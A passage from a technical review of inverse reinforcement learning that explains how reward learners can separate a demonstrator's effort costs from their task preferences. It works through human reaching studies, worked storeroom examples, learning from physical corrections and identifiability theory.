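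To see why a mixture did better, Berret and colleagues simulated the reaches again using each cost alone and using one fixed mixture for all participants. From two of the postures, most participants' fingertips followed a path that bowed slightly upwards. Minimising energy alone made the simulated path bow too much, and minimising joint acceleration alone made it bow the other way. The mixture came closest to the recorded paths overall, but joint smoothness alone better predicted the height at which people touched the bar, with an error of about 5 cm, compared with 8 cm for the mixture, 11 cm for energy and 23 cm for neural effort. The mixture also had some advantage in this comparison because the researchers had chosen its proportions using the same reaches.

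The study required every simulated reach to touch the bar and to take as long as the real one, so the weights describe only how people trade one bodily cost against another. A reward learner also needs to know how much energy someone would spend to touch the bar rather than miss it, or to touch it sooner, and the weights don't show this. The cursor example does show how a person weighs effort against task error, because the person is free to leave some of the error uncorrected.

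### Weights that change during a reach

People may care about different things at different moments of a reach, such as stopping precisely at the end. Letting the weights change over time can represent this, but it multiplies the number of unknowns and makes the bilevel method even slower. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster method that needs few recordings.

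Minimal-observation IRL is a form of maximum-entropy IRL, with costs in place of rewards. It compares the person's movement with a few alternatives that it generates as it goes, whereas an ideal calculation would use every movement the person could have made. In each round, it finds the change in weights that would make the person's movement most probable relative to these alternatives. It then solves for the best movement under the new weights and checks whether this is closer to the recording in both joint angles and joint speeds. If it isn't, the method tries a quarter of the change, then a quarter of that, up to ten times. Alternatives that are already very improbable under the current weights have little effect on the calculation, which helps the method work with a small set.

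Mehrdad and colleagues tested seven candidate costs on two people from the bar-touching data: mechanical energy, torque, torque change, the geodesic cost, hand speed, joint speed and joint acceleration. They fitted the weights for each posture on ten of one person's reaches, then predicted that person's other ten and the second person's twenty. The average errors in joint angle were as follows.

| Weights during the reach | Reaches used for fitting | Same person's other reaches | Second person's reaches |
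|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| Six phases | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| Eight phases | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Letting the weights change during the reach clearly helped, even for a person whose reaches were not used to estimate them. Going from six phases to eight improved the fit for the first person but not for the second, which suggests that some of the extra weights captured the first person's habits. With only two people, the difference could also be due to chance. Joint acceleration had the largest weight at the start and end of the reach, and energy contributed little.

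In a later, larger study, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single cost function could explain the reaches of 15 people from the same data. The weights could now change every two samples of the recording. They fitted a separate cost for each person and posture, then one for each person, and finally one for everybody, and compared these with fixed weights from the bilevel method. Averaging their results over the five postures gives these errors.

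| Cost function | Number of separate fits | Average error in joint angle |
|---|---|---|
| One for each person and posture | 75 | 9.7° |
| One for each person | 15 | 12.5° |
| One for everybody | 1 | 12.5° |
| Fixed weights from the bilevel method | – | 15.7° |

Mehrdad and colleagues report that the shared cost reduces the error by 27.65%, but their results for the separate postures work out to a reduction of about 20%. Their overall error for the shared cost, 11.17°, may be a copying mistake, because the same figure appears in another of their tables for one posture under a different fit.

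The shared cost predicted people's reaches as well as a cost fitted to each person. This is the study's best evidence for a common principle, at least in this task. A separate cost for each starting posture predicted the reaches even better, so the shared cost probably omits something that depends on posture. All 15 people contributed reaches to the shared fit, so the study doesn't show how well the shared cost would predict a new person's reaches.

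Joint acceleration again dominated, especially near the start and end of the movement, and torque change mattered somewhat in the middle. Energy had little weight. This contradicts the 2011 result, although both analyses used the same recordings.

Mehrdad and colleagues offer two explanations. The 2011 method held one weight fixed, which may have constrained the others. The 2011 weights also predict joint angles poorly, so many other mixtures might have fitted about as well, and the large share for energy may not be reliable. But the 2011 method fitted fingertip paths, so comparing joint angles puts it at a disadvantage. Also, only the older list of candidates included jerk. In the two postures where the 2011 analysis needed energy to make the path bow upwards, the shared cost improved on the fixed weights by only 0.8° and 2.2°, compared with 8.3° in the posture where it helped most.

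Flexible weights can also hide a missing term. None of the seven candidates measures accuracy. If people slow down near the bar to avoid missing it, a method without an accuracy term can reproduce this by raising the weight on acceleration at the end of the reach. The prediction will be good, but part of the apparent bodily cost will actually reflect concern for the task.

### How reliable the weights are

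Two analyses of the same recordings can yield different weights for energy because, when cost terms are correlated, different weights can produce nearly the same movement. Suppose the person in the cursor example has an effort weight of 2, and the researcher includes two candidate terms, one for force and one for jerkiness. If both terms equal u² in this task, the researcher can infer from the recording only that their weights add up to 2. Assigning all of that weight to force, all of it to jerkiness, or half to each would predict the same movement.

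How the researcher divides the effort weight between force and jerkiness matters when the task changes. Suppose the cursor's handle becomes heavier, so that every correction takes twice the force but is no jerkier. The force term quadruples, so the total effort weight becomes 8 if the researcher assigned it all to force, 2 if all to jerkiness, and 5 if half to each. The person should then remove 30%, 50% or 36% of the error at each step, respectively. Recordings with both handles would show which division is right, but more recordings with the light handle would not.

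Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, found the same problem in simulation. They generated one reach by a two-joint arm from known weights on five cost terms, added between 0.1° and 10° of random noise to each joint, and tried to recover the weights. The recovered weights were close to the true ones at most noise levels, but at some levels they were wrong even though the recovered movement was nearly right. They attribute this to correlated terms, such as joint speed and joint jerk, and recommend fitting more than one movement.

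Because the bilevel method is so slow, many researchers have used a shortcut that avoids solving for the best movement. The slope of the total cost is zero at the best movement, so the shortcut finds the weights that bring the slope at the recorded movement closest to zero. But real recordings are never exactly optimal, and Bečanović and colleagues cite work in which noise of only 0.1° produced very wrong weights.

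Small errors in the recorded joint angle can produce errors in the calculated acceleration that are larger than the true acceleration. At 100 samples a second, independent angle errors of 0.1° become acceleration errors of roughly 2,400 degrees per second squared, while the true acceleration in a smooth 70° turn lasting 0.7 seconds peaks at about 800. Filtering the recording removes much of this noise, but it also changes the smoothness that the researcher wants to measure.

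Bečanović and colleagues propose a method that searches for the weights and the movement together. It looks for the movement closest to the recording that satisfies the zero-slope condition exactly, so noise in the recording affects the comparison but not the condition. The method took 0.55 seconds on average, compared with 8.24 seconds for the bilevel method, and gave equivalent results. A slope of zero doesn't guarantee that a movement has the lowest cost. The simulation also used a simple arm and a list of cost terms that included the correct ones.

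With real people, nobody knows whether the list of candidate costs is correct, and the procedure returns weights either way. Two of the twenty people who touched the bar varied their aim so widely that they can't have been saving much energy, but the 2011 method still found weights for them, with errors of just over 6 cm.

Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, devised a test for missing terms. It measures how far the recording lies from the nearest movement that would be optimal under some choice of weights. In the cursor example, each ratio q/r produces errors that shrink by a constant fraction at each step. Suppose the recorded errors are 10, 5 and 0 cm, perhaps because the person had to finish in two steps and the cost leaves out the deadline. The closest sequence that any ratio produces is about 10, 3.9 and 1.5 cm, which is 1.9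 cm away, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the recording is accurate to a millimetre, a gap that large means something is missing from the cost.

The exact distance is usually too hard to compute for real movements, so Bečanović and colleagues calculate a lower bound. If the lower bound is larger than the error a researcher can accept, no choice of weights for the listed cost terms will fit the movement closely enough. In a small example with five cost terms and 100 noisy points, the lower bound averaged 3.78 and the true distance 4.09. The zero-slope shortcut chose solutions 6.98 away on average, so relying on it would have made the list look worse than it was. The bound requires costs of a simple mathematical form, and the paper demonstrates it only on toy problems.

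The test can reject a list of cost terms, but it can't show that a list is right. A long list with weights that change from moment to moment can closely fit almost any movement, so it will pass whether or not it includes what the person cares about. Correlated terms also pass, because adding a redundant term never increases the distance. To find out whether a weight on energy reflects a real dislike of using energy, a researcher has to change how much energy the movement takes and see whether the person moves as that weight predicts.

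## Building an effort term into a reward learner

An effort weight helps a reward learner only if it is part of the learner's model of how the demonstrator chooses. The learner should plan as someone with the demonstrator's body and dislike of effort would, compare that plan with what the demonstrator did, and adjust the task reward until the two agree. It can then give the robot the task reward without the effort term.

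### The objective and its gradient

The learner needs demonstrations, task features, effort features and a model of the demonstrator's body that predicts the result of each action and the effort it takes. If the person teaches the robot with a joystick, the model must also cover the joystick, since a movement that is easy by hand may take dozens of joystick commands.

For a trajectory ξ, let Φ(ξ) be its task features, such as how many boxes end up on each shelf, E(ξ) its total effort and T(ξ) its duration. The demonstrator's total utility is

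U(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) − λE(ξ) − κT(ξ).

Here θ is the list of task weights that the learner is looking for, and θ·Φ(ξ) multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. In maximum-entropy IRL with deterministic transitions, the person produces this trajectory with probability

P(ξ) = exp(βU(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(βU) over every trajectory the person could have produced. The learner wants the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is β × (average U) − log Z, and its slopes are

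- for θ: β × (observed Φ − predicted Φ)
- for λ: β × (predicted E − observed E)
- for κ: β × (predicted T − observed T)

The observed values are averages over the demonstrations. The predicted values, which come from the slope of log Z, are averages over what a person with the current weights would do. So the learner raises λ when the person exerts less effort than predicted.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that most IRL algorithms repeat two coupled steps. In the penalised version, the learner plans with the current weights and then corrects them.

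```
Inputs:  demonstrations
         body model: transitions, and the effort E and
                     duration T of each trajectory
         task features Φ
         λ and κ: fixed values, priors or starting guesses

set θ to 0
repeat until the weights stop changing:
    U = θ·Φ − λE − κT
    plan with U and the body model to get a softmax policy
    compute the average Φ, E and T under that policy
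    θ = θ + step × β × (observed Φ − predicted Φ)
    if λ is not fixed:
        λ = λ + step × [β × (predicted E − observed E)
                        + slope of log prior / number of demonstrations]
    if κ is not fixed:
        update κ in the same way, using T
return θ·Φ and the uncertainty in θ; discard λE and κT
```

The slope of the log prior pulls λ towards the values the prior favours, and is zero if there is no prior. To find the uncertainty in θ, the learner can weight each combination of θ, λ and κ by its prior probability times the probability it gives the demonstrations, then measure the spread of θ under those weights.

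In the storeroom, let θ be the extra value of a box on the far shelf, whose true value is 2. The far shelf takes 3 extra units of effort, λ and β are both 1, and the person takes 27% of boxes there. Starting from θ = 0, the penalised learner predicts that the person will take 5% of boxes there. This is too low, so the learner raises θ until it reaches 2. An effort-blind learner starts by predicting 50%, which is too high, so it lowers θ until it reaches −1.

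### Why the correction cannot wait until the end

A learner could instead ignore effort while fitting and add it back afterwards. That would work in this storeroom, because −1 + 3 = 2, but not when one task weight covers cases that take different amounts of effort.

Suppose carrying a box to the far shelf takes 1 extra unit of effort for the light half of the boxes and 5 for the heavy half. The person still values the far shelf at 2 more for every box, so they take 73% of the light boxes there but only 5% of the heavy ones, or 39% overall. An effort-blind learner with a single weight for the far shelf infers a weight of −0.45. Adding back the average extra effort of 3 gives 2.55. Adding back each box's own extra effort gives 0.55 for light boxes and 4.55 for heavy ones, although the person values the shelf equally for both. With the effort penalty in the likelihood, the learner predicts both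 percentages correctly at θ = 2, and the fit converges there.

Applying the person's effort penalty only to the robot's final reward would be worse. In the original storeroom, this would subtract the person's effort twice, lowering the effort-blind estimate from −1 to −4.

In a task with many steps, the value Q of each action has to include the penalty, so that the learner counts the effort still to come. Someone who puts the cups down at the top of the stairs is avoiding the stairs ahead. A learner that penalized only the effort of the current action would miss this, because putting the cups down takes very little effort.

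### Fixing λ, giving it a prior or learning it

When all the boxes are alike, the person's choices determine only θ − 3λ, which equals −1, so the estimate of θ depends on how the learner treats λ.

| Treatment of λ | Inferred extra value of the far shelf |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 (correct) | 2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3 | 2, with standard deviation 0.9 |
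| Learned, starting from λ = 0 | −0.1 |
| Learned, starting from λ = 1 | 0.2 |

All five combinations fit the person's choices equally well. The learner stops at the first combination that fits, so its estimates depend on its starting guess. Here, two learners with the same data and algorithm but different starting guesses rank the shelves in opposite orders.

Fixing λ is reasonable when someone has measured it for the demonstrator and this kind of work. If the value is wrong, the error won't show in the learner's output, and more data will make the learner more confident in the wrong reward estimate.

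*MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) derives the gradient for a closely related case, in which part of the demonstrator's reward is already fixed. A person watches a robot follow a working policy and takes over whenever they want something different. The paper models the person's reward as the reward behind the robot's policy plus an unknown residual. The fixed part stays in the exponent and in Z, while the learner updates only the residual's weights. Replacing the fixed part with −λE gives the fixed-λ learner. After learning, the robot in *MEReQ* pursues both parts of the reward, whereas a learner that corrects for effort discards the fixed part.

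A prior on λ represents the learner's uncertainty about its value. In the storeroom, a prior with mean 1 gives a 99% probability that the far shelf is better, but a prior with mean 0.5 and the same spread gives only 71%. Watching the person put away more boxes changes neither figure, because their choices carry no separate information about λ. A prior therefore fails when it is too narrow or when it is based on people unlike the demonstrator.

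The prior could come from weights recovered from recorded movement. Mehrdad and colleagues fitted a single cost function to 15 people, which suggests that people may share the form of E, at least for reaching. But the function's weights only relate bodily costs to each other, so they don't give a value for λ.

The same person's behaviour in other tasks may be a better source. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, assume that all of a demonstrator's tasks share a baseline reward, and treat each task's reward as a variation on it. In simulated path planning with few demonstrations, this made the learned rewards significantly more accurate. They also applied the method to the movements of a patient in rehabilitation, for whom a prior based on healthy people could be badly wrong.

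*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) models a person who optimises a known reward for each task plus an unknown personal reward that stays the same across tasks. If the personal reward contained only effort, a learner could estimate it from those tasks and subtract it in new ones. However, the paper uses the personal reward to represent safety concerns and general preferences, and subtracting it would remove these too.

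In the storeroom with light and heavy boxes, the learner can infer λ from the demonstrations alone. The light boxes give θ − λ = 1 and the heavy ones give θ − 5λ = −3, so λ = 1 and θ = 2. Without such variation in effort, the learner can't separate λ from θ. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that a reward will transfer if transitions differ enough across environments, even if the data don't fully identify the reward.

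Giving the learner more freedom than a single λ makes the problem worse. Shah and colleagues note that a person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, so a learner that can assume any bias may infer the opposite of what the person wants. Shah and colleagues avoid this by assuming, among other things, that the demonstrator is close to optimal. An effort term also needs restrictions, such as measuring the form of E and keeping λ the same across similar tasks.

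### Separating people from their shared goal

If several people demonstrate the same task, a learner can try to separate what they have in common from what is particular to each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) models each person's reward weights as θ + ε, where everyone shares θ and each person has their own ε and β. The learner adjusts each person's ε to match that person's average features, and adjusts θ to match everyone's, giving more weight to people with a high β.

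The personal term could represent an effort cost, but maximising the likelihood does not ensure that it does. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood but is not necessarily the only value that does. Subtracting any amount from θ and adding it to every ε leaves all the predictions unchanged.

This matters for effort because nearly everyone dislikes it. Suppose three people all value the far shelf at 2 more than the near one, but have effort weights of 1, 1.5 and 2. Their net preferences for the far shelf are −1, −2.5 and −4. A learner that keeps the personal terms small will set θ to −2.5 and the personal terms to 1.5, 0 and −1.5. This removes only the differences in their dislike of effort and leaves the average dislike in the shared goal. The correct personal terms are −3, −4.5 and −6. To find them, the learner must constrain each personal term to equal −λE,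 with a separate λ for each person, and it still needs information about the size of λ.

### Charging for a push

Some robots learn while they work, from people who push them when they do something wrong. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the example of a robot arm that carries a coffee mug too high above a table until someone pushes it down. They write the person's reward at each moment as

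θ·φ − λ‖u‖²,

where φ is the list of task features and ‖u‖² is the squared size of the torques the person applies. The robot plans its own path using θ·φ alone. This is the separation that an effort-corrected learner needs, with the penalty in the model of the person and only the task reward in the robot's planner.

The exact inference is too slow for a robot that has to respond during the push, so Losey and colleagues simplify it. They bend the robot's planned path in the direction of the push and treat the result as the path the person intended. In their model, an intended path is more probable if it has a higher task reward and lies closer to the planned path, with λ multiplying the squared distance between them. They then approximate Z using the robot's planned path, which leads to a simple update:

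new θ = old θ + α × (Φ of the intended path − Φ of the planned path).

λ has dropped out. Within this approximation, the effort of the push is the same whatever the person wants, so it can't favour one θ over another. In the exact calculation it does matter, because someone who wants a bigger change will accept more effort.

Suppose a person values each centimetre they lower the mug at θ = 4, and a push of x cm has an effort cost of λx². The best push is θ/(2λ), so a person with λ = 0.2 pushes the mug down 10 cm and a person with λ = 0.4 pushes it down 5 cm. The exact likelihood peaks at θ = 2λx, which is 4 for both. Starting from 0 with α = 0.4, the simplified update gives 4 for the first person but only 2 for the second. In effect, the update uses α in place of 2λ, so a single value of α gives the correct θ for only one of them.

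The person can limit the damage by pushing again, but the extra pushing falls on whoever finds it hardest. In two user studies with a seven-joint arm, Losey and colleagues found that people could teach the robot by pushing it and preferred robots that learned from the pushes. Those comparisons don't show what the effort term contributed.

Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, keep effort in the calculation of Z. They score a series of pushes by the task reward of the resulting paths minus a penalty on the total squared effort. They compare this score with the best score a person with the same θ could have achieved with the same number of pushes. In the mug example, the best possible score is θ²/(4λ), so λ stays in the inference and the estimate of θ is correctly 4 for both people. Finding the best score is slow, so they compute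 it in advance for a set of possible θ values.

In a test of the method, nine people corrected two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. People could push only one arm at a time, so every push towards the right place also squeezed or stretched the bag until they moved the other arm. The learner picked the right reward from three candidates 82% of the time. A learner that treated each push separately was correct 31% of the time, no better than guessing, and one that used only the final path was correct 53% of the time.

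Both weaker learners also had an effort penalty, so the improvement came from considering the pushes together. The experimenters told people which reward to teach and asked them to minimise their effort, so the study does not show how much people limit their effort without those instructions.

A person may also decide not to push at all. Intervening takes attention and effort, so they may let a small fault pass even though they dislike it. Chen and colleagues treat the early part of any stretch without an intervention as good enough, and measure success by how rarely the person intervenes. A robot that treats a lack of intervention as approval will learn that the fault is acceptable. To avoid this, the effort term has to apply to the decision to intervene as well as to the movement that follows.

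### Charging for corrections but not demonstrations

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use an effort term for one kind of teaching and leave it out for the other. Their formulas are costs, so the signs are reversed:

- for a correction during the task: θ·Φ(x) + λ‖u‖²
- for a full demonstration: θ·Φ(x)

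Here x is the series of states the robot passes through. For demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues assume the person cares mainly about where the robot goes, not the actions needed to get it there. For corrections, they assume the person would rather let the robot do the work.

These assumptions can lead a robot to learn two different preferences from the same person. Suppose someone wants the arm to pass 20 cm from a laptop, with a task cost of (x − 20)² for passing at x cm. Moving the arm aside by x cm has an effort cost of x². The total cost is lowest at 10 cm, so the person moves the arm that far. The robot infers a preferred distance of 10 cm from a demonstration, but 20 cm from a correction of the same size with λ = 1.

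Ignoring the demonstrator's effort does little harm if the robot is easy to guide. Robots often use their motors to cancel the weight of the arm while a person guides it. If this lowers the effort weight to 0.1, the person leaves 18 cm and the robot's estimate is nearly right. Ignoring effort is riskier if the arm is stiff or the person is weak.

The demonstration model used by Bobu and colleagues makes the problem harder to notice because one of its task features is efficiency, measured by the squared speed of the robot along its path. If someone guides the arm slowly because fast movement is tiring, the learned weight on efficiency will include that effort cost, and the person will appear to want a slow robot.

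Fixing the scale of the weights can also introduce an assumption about effort. Bobu and colleagues note that doubling θ and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so they restrict θ to a length of 1 to compare values of β. Doing this while also holding λ fixed sets in advance how much the person is assumed to mind effort relative to the task as a whole.

Bobu and colleagues have another use for effort in corrections, which is to detect when the robot has misunderstood. After each push, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. It then estimates β as

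k / [2λ × (squared size of the actual push − squared size of the smallest push)],

where k is the number of separate torques the person can apply. If the robot knows only about height and someone pushes it mostly sideways, the person has spent far more effort than the change in height required. The estimate of β is then low, and the robot barely changes θ. This is sensible if people avoid pointless effort, since the sideways push probably had a purpose that the robot's features don't cover. But a person with a tremor also uses more force than necessary, and the robot might ignore what they are trying to teach it.

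### Limiting the alternatives

Z covers every trajectory that the person could have produced, so a learner can also allow for a demonstrator's limits by shortening this list, known as the choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey start with a list that contains only the demonstrations and add three kinds of alternative:

- noisy ones, which bend the demonstrated path slightly, as a slip of the joystick would
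- sparse ones, which stay near the path but use fewer commands
- consistent ones, which stay near the path but change the commands less

The learner then applies the usual softmax model to this list, with no effort cost.

Waiting for the person to demonstrate the alternatives would take too long, because people teaching a task avoid showing it done badly. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone with β = 5 must either tilt a cup or tip it over completely, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing it tipped over even once in 50 demonstrations.

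The rule for generating alternatives also contains an effort weight, λ. To find a sparse alternative, the method minimises the squared distance from the demonstrated path plus λ times the squared total size of the commands. Because λ weighs commands against distance between paths rather than against task reward, the learner doesn't need to know how much the person minds effort. Someone still has to choose λ, and Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that the right settings may depend on the environment.

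Their study with ten students also tested a learner that used only noisy alternatives, and it did worse than the full method. On a seven-point survey, participants rated the full method significantly higher than both that learner and standard Bayesian IRL (p < 0.01). In four simulated environments, the full method also recovered the intended reward from flawed demonstrations.

These tests favour a hard limit because nobody in them could have done better by trying harder. Like the students with their joystick, the simulated people had fixed limits. They could see only a short distance, could not change their commands quickly enough, or could steer only one of three cars at a time. The tests don't show how well the method handles someone who could do better but avoids the effort.

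Limiting the choice set is equivalent to giving every listed alternative zero effort cost and every other alternative infinite effort cost. In the storeroom, if the person never uses the far shelf, the learner can leave it off the list and avoid concluding that they dislike it. But the method puts every demonstrated trajectory on a single list, so the far shelf is included once the person places even one box there. The learner then compares the two shelves as if both took no effort, and after enough boxes it reaches the same answer, −1, as a learner that ignores effort. A finite effort cost handles both cases, provided λ is right.

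The hard limit has an advantage when the person always falls short. Spilling three-quarters of the coffee is better than spilling all of it, so the learner gives a positive weight to keeping the cup upright. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot can then keep the cup level, even though the person could not. But the learner can also extrapolate too far. If someone puts a box on a waist-high shelf instead of the floor, the learner may infer that they value height, and the robot will then use the top shelf. That is right if the person only wanted to avoid lifting the box higher, but wrong if they like to have it within reach.

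The alternatives need to be easier than the demonstration as well as similar to it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to score a person's input above nearby variations, using a state-only reward. If someone who wants 20 cm of clearance stops pushing at 10 cm, a variation that reaches 12 cm would get a lower score, even though the person would have been happier with it. The person avoided that variation because it took more effort.

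A learner can use both methods in one model, with a choice set for what the person cannot do and λE for what they would rather avoid. Someone who uses a wheelchair may be unable to reach the top shelf however much they want a box there. A learner with only an effort term would need a very large λ to explain why the person never uses that shelf, and would then overestimate how much effort affects their choices among the shelves they can reach.

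## What data can tell effort apart from preference

When the boxes in the storeroom are all alike, the learner can infer from the person's choices only that 3λ − θ = 1, where θ is the extra value of a box on the far shelf. This equation holds for someone who doesn't mind effort (λ = 0) and prefers the near shelf by 1, and also for someone with λ = 1 who prefers the far shelf by 2. As long as the easier option always leads to the same outcome, an analyst can explain the same choices by a liking for that outcome or by a dislike of effort.

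### One person in one setting

In tasks with many steps, even the total reward is uncertain, before anyone tries to split it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a person who follows the softmax choice model and whose choice probabilities the learner knows perfectly. Pick any number v(s) as the value of being in each state. They prove that exactly one reward function produces both those values and the person's behaviour:

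r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only n × (k − 1) independent constraints. This leaves n numbers undetermined, which is why v is free.

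This freedom lets an analyst describe effort as a preference. Suppose a person with γ = 0.9 can move between upstairs and downstairs, with an effort cost of 1 for going down and 2 for coming up. The analyst could instead assign no effort cost to going down, a reward of 0.1 to each step the person stays upstairs, and a cost of 2.9 to coming up. Staying upstairs forever is then worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the person still loses 1 by going down. Coming back up regains that 1 a step later, when it is worth 0.9, which cancels the extra cost of 0.9 for coming up. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but only the second includes a preference for being upstairs.

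*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the ambiguity comes from the model, so a better algorithm can't remove it. It describes two conventions for choosing among the rewards, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Economists commonly set the reward of one action to zero in every state. If that action is staying put, the learner will choose the description in which going down has an effort cost, because staying earns nothing on either floor in that description. This is correct if the person finds the stairs tiring, but not if they like being upstairs.

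*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It also notes that behaviour does not determine the reward in situations the demonstrator never reaches. The options that take the most effort are the most likely to be missing from a short record.

### If the way of choosing is also unknown

Both descriptions of the person on the stairs assume the softmax model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner can infer without knowing the planner, which is their name for the process that turns what people want into what they do. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward is.

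Three odd explanations therefore fit any person's behavior. The person in the storeroom may want nothing and shelve boxes by rote. They may want to do exactly what they do at each moment, for its own sake. Or they may want to avoid exactly what they do, and always choose the worst action by their own standard.

When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. The odd explanations are close to the shortest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Flipping the sign of the reward and reversing the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an explanation with the person's real reward is about as simple as one with its opposite. Observing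 the person in more settings doesn't necessarily help either, because an unrestricted planner can do anything in a new setting.

Their claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the odd ones is less secure. They present it as a conjecture, and support it by pointing to how much detail about human biases such an account would contain and how much people disagree about what is rational. But the difficulty with effort follows from the weaker result alone, that behaviour without assumptions doesn't determine a reward.

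Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few minimal assumptions will suffice given enough data. Subtracting λE from the task reward is one such assumption, provided λ can't be negative and stays the same across settings. It rules out a person who always picks the worst action, but a learner could still mistake someone who works by rote for someone with λ = 0 who likes the near shelf.

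### What a change of setting adds

Once the learner assumes a softmax model, a second setting can remove most of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors, or sufficiently different transitions, determine that reward up to a constant. In the stairs example, the second demonstrator could be less patient, with γ = 0.5. If going down takes effort, this person also loses 1 by going down. If people stay upstairs because they enjoy being there, staying for good is worth only 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to this person, who will go down much more readily.

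A deadline can do the same for one person. On the last step before the deadline, the effort of going down still has a cost of 1, but one more step upstairs is worth only 0.1. Cao and colleagues show when this works in general. The reward must not change over time, the learner must know what each final state is worth, and the person must have enough different ways of spending the time.

The theorem about two demonstrators also requires the learner to know how patient each one is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where the learner doesn't know this, and searches over discount factors in steps of 0.01. In its main experiments, only the true discount factors allowed rewards that reproduced the behaviour. But in a toy problem with just two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors allowed such a reward, and about 40% of those rewards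 generalised poorly to new tasks.

Other researchers have worked out which settings are informative. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that holds exactly when the demonstrators' behavior determines the reward. The paper also covers rewards that are weighted sums of listed features. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let the learner choose the settings. If the learner can impose any transitions, a small number of experiments recovers as much of the reward as any method could. If it has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative setting each time is nearly the best strategy.

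These results assume that the total reward, including the cost of acting, is the same in every setting. Effort can violate this assumption, because a stronger person, or the same person with a cart, has a different total reward even if they value the shelves identically. An engineer therefore has to measure the effort in each setting, include it as a feature, and assume that its weight λ stays the same. The learner can then solve for θ and λ if effort and outcomes vary separately.

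Cao and colleagues also give a condition for a state-only reward to explain someone's behaviour, which can be used to test for effort costs. If two actions lead to the same next state, a state-only reward makes them equally good, so a softmax demonstrator should choose them equally often. Suppose the person in the storeroom can reach the far shelf along the aisle for 4 units of effort or over a step for 5, and takes the aisle 73% of the time. No state-only reward predicts this. If the routes differ only in effort, the log-odds of 1 in favour of the aisle come from the 1 unit of effort it saves, so λ = 1, and the equation 3λ − θ = 1 then gives θ = 2. However, passing the test doesn't rule out effort costs. In the original storeroom, a state-only reward that favours the near shelf fits the behaviour perfectly.

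More demonstrators can help even without a model of how they choose. With one demonstrator and a stated limit of 1.5 on that person's shortfall, the method of Kim and colleagues left the ranking of the shelves open, and the near shelf could be better by as much as 5.6. Suppose a second demonstrator minds effort a tenth as much and takes 85% of boxes to the far shelf. This person's shortfall is about 0.3. If someone correctly states a limit of 0.35 on it, the near shelf can be better by at most 0.4.

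Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never widens the range of possible rewards, and that the range can narrow toward the correct reward even when no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators together rule out the wrong rewards. Both guarantees require the stated limits to be correct.

### Change the effort and keep the goal

The most direct experiment is to make the far shelf easier to reach and see whether the person uses it more. A cart cuts the effort of carrying to a third, so the far shelf takes 1 extra unit of effort instead of 3.

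| Setting | Extra effort of the far shelf | Boxes on the near shelf | Log-odds of the near shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3 | 73% | +1 |
| With the cart | 1 | 27% | −1 |

Under the softmax model,

log-odds of the near shelf = βλ × (extra effort) − βθ.

The log-odds fall by 2 when the extra effort falls by 2, so the slope βλ is 1. Extending the line to zero extra effort gives an intercept of −2, so βθ is 2. Dividing βθ by βλ cancels β and gives θ/λ = 2. To this person, a box on the far shelf is worth 2 more units of effort than a box on the near shelf.

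We can be more confident about which shelf the person prefers than about how strongly they prefer it. Even with the cart, the far shelf takes more effort, yet the person mostly uses it. If effort is the only cost and people don't seek it out, the person must value the far shelf more, and we can conclude this without measuring effort. The size of the preference depends on the effort measurements. An engineer who thought the cart left an effort gap of 2 would draw a steeper line and estimate the preference at 2.5 units.

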